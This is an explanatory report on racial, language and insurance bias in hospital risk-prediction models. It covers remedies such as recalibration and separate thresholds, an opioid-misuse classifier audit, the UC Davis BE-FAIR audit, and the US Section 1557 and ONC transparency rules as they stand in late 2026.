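Verifying the language field is one of the cheaper options. In the Toronto audit, an investigator checked 323 patients in person, and a sample of that size can correct an audit without anyone fixing every record. Of the patients recorded as preferring English, 16.5% actually preferred another language. Of those recorded as preferring another language, 7.5% preferred English. Suppose the recorded groups have readmission rates of 11.7% and 19.2%. If a and b are the true rates for patients who prefer English and patients who prefer another language, then

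0.835a + 0.165b = 11.7%

0.075a + 0.925b = 19.2%

Solving for the true readmission rates gives about 10% and 20%, so the true gap is ten points, not seven and a half. The method assumes that, among patients with the same true language preference, those with wrong entries are readmitted as often as those with correct ones. That may be false if the patients with wrong entries are those who struggle most. The method also corrects only the averages. To get a patient an interpreter, staff need to know that patient's language, and they should ask directly whether the patient wants an interpreter.

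Race and ethnicity data need similar care. *Impact of Healthcare Algorithms on Racial and Ethnic Disparities* (Tipton, Leas and Flores, 2023), a review for the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, included 44 studies of ways to reduce bias. In 27 of them, the researchers did not describe how race and ethnicity data were collected. In another, a program assigned race and ethnicity from people's names. Patients should be able to report their own race and ethnicity, but those who arrive unconscious can't. Hospitals have good reason to ask again later or to ask relatives, given the high death rates among intensive-care patients of unknown race.

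Questions about social needs can also improve predictions. Tipton and colleagues describe a study of Medicare patients that added seven social measures, including education, financial strain and access to care, to age, sex and illness. The model with all these measures best predicted hospital stays and deaths for both Black and White patients. Without the social measures, the models tended to underestimate Black patients' risk of going to hospital and overestimate their risk of death.

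Low response rates, like the one at the Toronto family practice, can undo much of this benefit, because patients with the least data in their records are probably the least likely to fill in a questionnaire. A questionnaire given only at appointments will miss people who can't afford appointments. Phone calls in the patient's language would reach some of them but would cost more.

Testing a random sample of untested patients would give the most direct evidence of hidden illness, but it would require many people. If 5% of untested patients in one group and 7% in another were ill, a study would need to test about 2,200 in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If half of those invited declined, the study would have to invite nearly 9,000 people across both groups. Those who declined might also be the sickest or the most worried about the bill.

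Insurance claims are usually a cheaper way to find outcomes at other hospitals than contacting patients, as in the Duke readmission study, but they miss people without insurance. To check whether it misses more readmissions in one group, a hospital could sometimes ask an insurer for totals by group instead of named records, which would reduce the risk to privacy. Recording that a patient needs an interpreter is useful in care and reveals much less than recording immigration status, which could put the patient in danger.

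### Reweighting and recalibrating

Reweighting makes some patients count for more in training. If Black patients make up 4% of the data, for example, the program could count each of them five times, so that errors in predictions about them matter more. Park and colleagues, in a study that Tipton and colleagues reviewed, compared three ways of reducing bias in a model of postpartum depression among women with Medicaid. Reweighting worked better than removing race, and a mathematical penalty intended to limit the influence of race had no significant effect.

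Reweighting can help when a group is too small to influence the model, but it doesn't correct wrong labels. If a patient whose depression was missed is labeled as not depressed, counting that record five times in training does more harm than counting it once.

To recalibrate a model, the hospital fits a new intercept, and sometimes a new slope, to each group's recorded outcomes. This changes the predicted probabilities but keeps the ranking of patients within each group. It requires enough accurately recorded outcomes in every group. If a group's deaths are missing from the record, recalibration lowers that group's predicted risk to match the incomplete data.

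A hospital could also build a separate model for each group. According to Tipton and colleagues, Limdi and colleagues found that separate formulas for Black and White patients predicted the right dose of warfarin, a blood thinner, better than a combined formula that adjusted for race. But in the colorectal cancer study, separate models ranked patients less accurately overall. *Toward Fairness in Machine Learning Models for Predicting Treatment Retention* objects that racial categories overlap, so assigning each patient to a single model can misrepresent people and make social differences look biological.

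### Equal calibration or equal error rates

Even a perfectly calibrated model can have different error rates in different groups. In a hypothetical example, every predicted risk is correct, and the hospital flags patients whose predicted risk is at least 20%.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with a 5% risk | 800 | 600 |
| Patients with a 30% risk | 200 | 400 |
| Patients who fall ill | 100 | 150 |
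| Share of ill patients missed | 40% | 20% |
| Share of healthy patients flagged | 16% | 33% |

To miss only 20% of sick patients in group A as well, the hospital would have to flag half of that group's low-risk patients, or 400 people. They have the same 5% risk as the low-risk patients in group B, who would not be flagged. The share of healthy patients flagged in group A would also rise to 58%.

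The conflict follows from an identity:

false-alarm rate = [p ÷ (1 − p)] × [(1 − v) ÷ v] × (1 − m)

where p is the share of the group who are ill, v is the share of flagged patients who are ill, and m is the share of ill patients missed. If p differs between groups, then v, m and the false-alarm rate can't all be equal unless the predictions are perfect. Some researchers aim for "equal opportunity", which means an equal m. "Equalised odds" requires equal false-alarm rates as well. Foryciarz and colleagues tried such adjustments on a cardiovascular risk model. According to Tipton and colleagues, recalibrating by group could improve accuracy within a group while widening the gaps between groups, and equalising the odds made the model's overall calibration worse.

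*Development and multimodal validation of a substance misuse algorithm* reports a case of this trade-off. The algorithm missed similar shares of Black and White patients who misused substances, and wrongly flagged similar shares of those who did not. But 29% of the Black patients it flagged did not misuse substances, compared with 22% of the White patients it flagged.

Separate thresholds are easier to justify when the predictions are wrong for one group, as when the original SOFA score overestimated Black patients' risk of death. Tipton and colleagues describe a study of 111,885 intensive-care stays in which equalising the odds of death among patients who qualified for priority in a shortage would have required a SOFA limit two points higher for Black patients. Different thresholds would then help patients with the same real risk get more similar treatment.

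### The opioid-misuse classifier

A program that searches hospital notes for signs of opioid misuse, to find patients who need help, is a useful test of these remedies. "Heroin" and "substance abuse" were among the terms that most influenced its predictions. About a third of the patients it was trained on misused opioids, compared with only 1.1% at Rush University's hospital in Chicago. As a result, it predicted far too much misuse there and needed recalibration, according to *External validation of an opioid misuse machine learning classifier*.

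*Bias and fairness assessment of a natural language processing opioid misuse classifier* (2021) then compared the program's errors by race in 53,974 hospital stays. The label came from screening questions at admission, so it didn't depend on whether a doctor suspected misuse, though some patients may not have answered honestly. Among patients who misused opioids, the program missed 32% of Black patients and 17% of White patients. The researchers tried two repairs, and Tipton and colleagues report the results.

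| | Black patients missed | White patients missed |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold of 0.3 for everyone | 32% | 17% |
| Threshold of 0.2 for Black patients only | 25% | 17% (unchanged) |
| Recalibration by group | 24% | 21% |

The separate threshold probably left some real difference between Black and White patients, although Tipton and colleagues say that both repairs eliminated it, partly because the confidence intervals overlapped. The remaining gap was eight percentage points. In *External validation of an opioid misuse machine learning classifier*, 336 Black and 196 White patients reported misuse. With groups of about that size, the gap has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1 to 15 points.

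Recalibration narrowed the gap further, but partly by missing more White patients. It identified about 27 more Black patients and 8 fewer White patients than the original threshold did, by a rough calculation from the same counts.

The different rates of misuse don't explain the original gap. About 1.9% of Black patients and 0.8% of White patients reported misuse. A well-calibrated model usually gives higher scores to the group with more cases and misses a smaller share of those cases, as in the hypothetical example, but this model missed a larger share among Black patients. Its scores were probably too low for Black patients who misused opioids, perhaps because their notes contained less of the evidence it uses.

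The missed Black patients were also very ill, with higher predicted risks of readmission and death than the missed White patients and a higher predicted risk of death than the Black patients the program found. This strengthens the case for a lower threshold.

The researchers report that the repairs had little effect on other errors. Because misuse is rare, though, even small changes in the false alarm rate affect many people. Each additional percentage point would mean about 170 more Black patients flagged by mistake, compared with about 24 more true cases found by the lower threshold. Whether that is acceptable depends on what a flag leads to, since a private conversation with a trained nurse does much less harm than a permanent note about drug use.

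The repairs focused on Black and White patients. The program also missed 33% of cases in the "other" racial group, and the results of the repairs for that group appeared only in a graph.

### How much evidence there was of benefit to patients

The opioid study measured errors on past records and didn't test whether anyone got better care, which was typical in 2023. Tipton and colleagues found 58 relevant studies, of which 14 looked only at how algorithms affect racial disparities, 41 only at remedies, and 3 at both. Of the 44 studies of remedies, 26 compared models or simulated their effects, and only one was a randomised trial. More than half removed race from a formula, usually the kidney equation. The reviewers rated only eight as having a low risk of bias.

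The one trial tested whether genetic information improved warfarin dosing. The genetic information made no difference overall, and Black patients' treatment was less well controlled when it was used. The trial is a good reason to test plausible improvements before adopting them, but it isn't evidence about recalibration, separate thresholds or better labels.

Most of the studies reported that their remedy could reduce disparities. Tipton and colleagues couldn't tell whether any type of remedy generally works better than the others, because the studies covered such different diseases, patients and outcomes.

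Simulations also leave out how people respond to a prediction. Wang and colleagues cite an experiment in which judges read descriptions of defendants, some with an estimated risk of reoffending. Including the estimate lowered the chance of prison for affluent defendants from 59.5% to 44.4%, but raised it for relatively poor defendants from 45.8% to 61.2%. Doctors might also react differently to the same score depending on the patient.

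Some evidence comes from real changes in care. In 2005, the US introduced a new score for allocating donated lungs that did not use race. Before the change, 43.8% of Black patients and 30.8% of White patients died or became too sick for a transplant within three years of joining the waiting list. Afterwards, the figures were 14.0% and 13.3%. Other improvements in care could account for part of the fall, but the gap between the two groups nearly disappeared. More recently, Black patients received more kidney transplants after hospitals corrected those patients' waiting times.

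*Artificial intelligence for alcohol, opioid, and cannabis use disorders screening and management*, a September 2026 review, found an AI screening tool in use only for opioid use disorder. It also found that few prediction models for any substance had been tested on patients from outside the original study population, and that evaluations of racial bias were still uncommon.

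## Legal duties and hospital practice

US law requires hospitals to look for discrimination in the risk models they use, but it does not specify how to test a model or how large an error is acceptable. The main rule implements Section 1557 of the 2010 Affordable Care Act and applies to health programmes that receive money from the Department of Health and Human Services. It covers almost all hospitals because they treat Medicare or Medicaid patients.

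### What Section 1557 requires

The official text, eCFR's *Nondiscrimination in Health Programs or Activities* (2024), covers any "patient care decision support tool", automated or not, that a hospital uses in clinical decisions. Even a triage flowchart counts, according to the law firm guide Crowell & Moring's *HHS Applies Discrimination Prohibitions to Use of Automated and Non-Automated Patient Care*. Hospitals have three duties:

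- They must not use such a tool to discriminate by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability.
- They must make "reasonable efforts" to identify tools with inputs that measure any of these characteristics.
- For each tool they identify, they must make reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of discrimination from its use.

The ban took effect in July 2024. The other two duties have applied since 1 May 2025, according to McDermott Will & Emery's *Section 1557 Patient Care Decision Support Tools*.

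The duty to identify tools applies to most risk models, including many that leave out race, because age and sex are on the list. The spending model in the Obermeyer study used age and sex, so a hospital using it today would also have to consider the risk of racial discrimination. The second and third duties appear not to apply to a score built only from organ function, such as SOFA-2, although the general ban still covers its use.

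The rule does not prohibit using race as an input. It leaves unclear whether a hospital may set a lower threshold for one racial group, as the researchers did with the opioid-misuse classifier. Hospitals may take "nondiscriminatory steps" to overcome past barriers to a programme, but someone could challenge a race-based threshold as itself discriminatory.

The text of the 2024 rule does not define "reasonable efforts", but its preamble lists factors that the department's civil rights office may consider, including the hospital's size and resources and what the developer told the hospital about the tool. The duties fall on the hospital and usually not on the vendor, which may receive no federal money.

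Patients can complain to the hospital or to the civil rights office, but few know that a hospital has given them a score. The department can order a remedy for people kept out of a programme by discrimination, such as patients left out because of a faulty score, and can ultimately cut off funding. But an April 2025 executive order told federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing rules against unequal effects where there is no proof of intent, and most errors in risk models are of that kind.

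### Language and insurance

The rule defines national origin to include a group's linguistic characteristics. A hospital must state in its written policy that it does not discriminate based on limited English proficiency or primary language. A language field would therefore probably count as an input that measures national origin, although the rule's section on decision tools does not mention language fields.

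Other parts of the rule address information lost in consultations. Hospitals must offer a qualified interpreter free of charge when a patient needs one for meaningful access to care, and may not rely on a child to interpret except briefly in an emergency. They must also have a written procedure for identifying patients with limited English. Following these requirements would improve the data as well as the care, because the language field is often wrong for patients who prefer a language other than English.

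The rule does not list insurance, income or immigration status as protected characteristics. A model that works badly for uninsured patients does not break the rule for that reason alone, though it could if the result also amounted to discrimination by race or national origin. Medicare is a partial exception, because recording it as the insurance of a patient under 65 could arguably count as a measure of disability.

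### The transparency rules

A second set of federal requirements applied to companies that make record systems. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) runs a voluntary certification programme, and more than 96% of hospitals use certified software, according to Mintz's *HHS, ONC HTI-1 Final Rule Introduces New Transparency Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Since January 2025, certified software with a predictive tool has had to give users 31 "source attributes", according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026). These include who paid for the tool, whom it is meant for, what data it was trained on and how well it performs. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) also lists the tool's use of demographic data and of social determinants of health, such as housing. Developers also had to manage the tool's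 risks.

ONC is withdrawing these requirements. In *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*, its proposal for the rule known as HTI-5, ONC planned to remove 34 of the programme's 60 criteria and end the AI disclosures, often called "model cards". The final rule of October 2026 removes only 14 criteria but still ends the disclosures. It also ends developers' risk-management duties, according to Pennic's *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (2026). GAO's report to Congress, *Department of Health and Human Services*, confirms that the rule takes effect on 28 December 2026, except for a few amendments that follow on 1 January.

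| Requirement | Position in early December 2026 | Race | Language | Insurance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No discrimination through decision tools | In force | Yes | Yes, as national origin | No |
| Identify tools and reduce their risks | In force | Yes | Probably | No |
| Access to care for patients with limited English | In force | No | Yes | No |
| Source attributes and developers' risk management | Withdrawn from 28 December | Disclosure only | Disclosure only | Disclosure only, if the tool's description covers it |

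In October 2025, a court struck down the part of the Section 1557 rule that extended sex discrimination to gender identity, according to LeadingAge's *HHS No Longer Enforcing Prohibition Against Gender Identity Discrimination*. The official text of July 2026 still contained the cancelled words, so a provision's presence there does not prove that it can be enforced. But the ruling did not concern decision tools, and the rule provides that if a court strikes down one part, the rest survives.

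ONC gave several reasons for ending the disclosures: clinicians rarely opened them, compliance costs discouraged investment, and algorithm safety was a matter for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the nondiscrimination rule. Most public comments opposed the change. Some commenters replied that the disclosures' main readers were the hospital teams responsible for purchasing, governance and safety.

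The commenters have the better argument. A purchasing committee needs a description of training data to compare products, even if a nurse deciding whom to call has little use for it. Nonalgorithmic points out that many decision tools in record systems also fall outside FDA review, which leaves the nondiscrimination rule as the only federal check on them. To comply with that rule, a hospital has to know a tool's inputs, but it will soon lose its federal guarantee of getting that information from the vendor.

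### BE-FAIR at UC Davis

UC Davis Health, a University of California system with two hospitals and about 160,000 patients, has checked its own risk model. The model uses health records and insurance claims to predict who will have an unplanned hospital admission or emergency visit in the next 12 months. Staff review patients with a score of at least 60% and, with the primary care doctor's guidance, decide whether to offer them help from a care manager.

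*Developing and Applying the BE-FAIR Equity Framework* (Gupta, Sasaki and colleagues, 2025) describes a nine-step process that a team of clinicians, data specialists and health equity experts designed over two years. Before testing the model, the team looked for groups with missing data, asked patients about the use of algorithms in their care, and reviewed the health system's history with underserved communities. The developers chose 31 inputs from 215 candidates. The health system had already chosen the label because it wanted to reduce unplanned hospital use.

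The team then compared predictions with outcomes for 114,311 patients by race and ethnicity, gender and neighbourhood. It compared neighbourhoods using California's Healthy Places Index, which rates local living conditions. The table shows the results for unplanned admissions at the 60% threshold.

| Group | Admitted | AUROC | Share of admitted patients flagged | Share of flagged patients admitted |
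|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 4.4% | 0.781 | 39.2% | 20.1% |
| Black | 8.9% | 0.792 | 51.1% | 33.5% |
| Hispanic | 4.9% | 0.757 | 35.1% | 25.2% |
| Asian or Pacific Islander | 3.6% | 0.781 | 30.0% | 20.5% |
| Multiracial | 4.4% | 0.786 | 36.8% | 27.2% |
| Least healthy quarter of neighbourhoods | 6.9% | 0.769 | 46.2% | 26.0% |
| Healthiest quarter of neighbourhoods | 3.0% | 0.765 | 27.1% | 17.9% |

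By the published estimates from the calibration test, Black and Hispanic patients had about 14% higher odds of admission than White patients with the same score, and this gap widened as scores rose. At the same score, the odds were also 28% higher for multiracial patients than for White patients, and 19% higher in the least healthy neighbourhoods than in the healthiest. A Black patient therefore had to be at higher risk than a White patient to reach the threshold. The model still caught a larger share of Black patients' admissions because more of them had high scores, so it seemed to favour Black patients when judged by that share alone.

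Gupta and colleagues say the model "underpredicted" risk for these groups, but this is true only relative to White patients. The developers trained it on equal numbers of patients with and without an event, so its predictions were far too high for everyone.

The project mostly changed how staff collected data and contacted patients. Staff were trained to record information from people with memory problems and to respond to concerns about mistreatment. Some patients had said that other demands on their time made it hard to answer the phone, so staff began calling at different times of the month. The team also wrote standard wording to tell patients that a model had selected them, and began reporting the model's performance to an oversight committee.

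The threshold stayed at 60%, which Gupta and colleagues say suited the staff's capacity and reduced potential bias for some groups. They report no separate recalibration for the groups with underpredicted risk, and no comparison of enrolment or health before and after the project. BE-FAIR is good evidence that a health system can find such errors, but it does not show that finding them led to fairer care.

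The audit also left out 31,470 patients with missing data, including everyone whose race was unknown. The team found no substantive differences between patients with and without missing values, but noted that patients of unknown race had conditions that made survey questions hard to answer. The published tests did not compare patients by language or insurance. Because the label was hospital use, the tests also could not detect patients who needed care but did not go to the hospital.

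### What reporting standards ask

A hospital that buys a model often has to rely on the developer's published tests. TRIPOD+AI, a 27-item checklist that Collins, Moons and colleagues published in 2024, sets out what papers on prediction models should report. Researchers should describe known health inequalities, explain any steps they took to make the model fair, and give performance with confidence intervals for key subgroups. They should also report whether they assessed the outcome in the same way across sociodemographic groups, which can reveal a faulty label that an ordinary subgroup audit may miss.

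TRIPOD-LLM (2025) extends the TRIPOD checklist to large language models, and PROBAST+AI (2025) helps readers judge whether a prediction study is biased or unsuitable for their patients. Under the STANDING Together recommendations (2024), those who compile a dataset should document which groups are missing, and those who use it should test model performance in groups at risk of harm.

These are all voluntary unless a journal or buyer requires them. TRIPOD+AI also lets researchers choose the subgroups, so a paper can follow it without reporting anything on language or insurance. To get this information, a hospital could list the groups it wants results for in its request to vendors.

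### Proposals from late 2026

Runquist, writing in November 2026, wants health-system leaders to use their purchasing power in this way because they decide which tools to buy, deploy and monitor. The article recommends that they set up oversight before using a tool, demand transparency from vendors, build equity into clinical work, and make disparities visible. It includes a pre-purchase checklist, sample contract clauses, and criteria for when to keep race or ancestry in a model. Runquist acknowledges that the evidence is deepest on bias against Black patients and has gaps for other groups. The article does not test whether its management recommendations reduce disparities.

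In England, the proposals put more weight on public involvement. *Observatory urges race equity to be central to the future of AI* (2026), from the independent NHS Race and Health Observatory, announced a September report, *Towards Trustworthy, Equitable AI in the NHS*, based on a national roundtable in July. The Observatory wants diverse communities involved early, to make AI in the National Health Service fairer and to build trust. Patients can also improve the data, as those at UC Davis did by explaining why they missed calls. But their involvement can't replace an audit, because patients can't see that their scores are systematically too low.

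### Cost, secrecy and the choice of groups

Cost is the most practical objection to these demands. Safety-net hospitals, which treat many uninsured and Medicaid patients, have small budgets and could benefit most from an audit. Gupta and colleagues reply that a part-time statistical analyst can do the evaluation, even for a vendor's model. That estimate covers the analysis but not two years of meetings or the staff training. Ending the federal disclosures may also move costs to hospitals. The government's estimated saving of $1.55 billion comes from reduced work for software developers, but each hospital that still wants the information will have to negotiate for it.

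A small hospital also has too few patients to measure a model's bias precisely. Pooling data with similar hospitals could solve this, though more money would not. BE-FAIR recommends such sharing for small groups. Runquist proposes a tiered approach for small and safety-net systems. It would make sense for these systems to start with the models used to allocate scarce help, where a ranking error can make a patient lose a place.

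Vendors may refuse to explain their models, citing trade secrets. A hospital can still run a subgroup audit without the program's code, since it needs only the predictions, the outcomes and each patient's group. But the hospital also needs a description of the label, because a model with a faulty label can pass such an audit, as the one in the Obermeyer study would have. Nonalgorithmic advises hospitals to write the 31 attributes into purchase contracts and to require them again with every update. A large hospital system may be able to insist on this, but a small one has less bargaining power and might do better to buy jointly with others.

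Outside checks on vendors can uncover serious problems. Medicare has been testing AI-assisted approval of treatments in six states, and within three months it sent compliance demands to four of the six vendors, according to records that Nonalgorithmic describes. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests, and the approval rate rose to 84% after clinicians reviewed them. These records don't concern racial bias, but they show why a hospital should track how often its staff overrule a model.

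The choice of which groups to compare is the easiest problem to overlook. If a model's predictions are too low for Hispanic patients who prefer Spanish and too high for those who prefer English, the errors can cancel out when a hospital tests the model only by race and ethnicity, and the hospital may wrongly believe that it has done its duty.

Checks for bias should cover language and insurance as well as race. The law already covers language. Insurance affects both illness and what the record contains, and the billing system already holds a rough version of it. Each added group makes the samples smaller and increases the number of false alarms, which is a good reason to choose the groups in advance and report the uncertainty.
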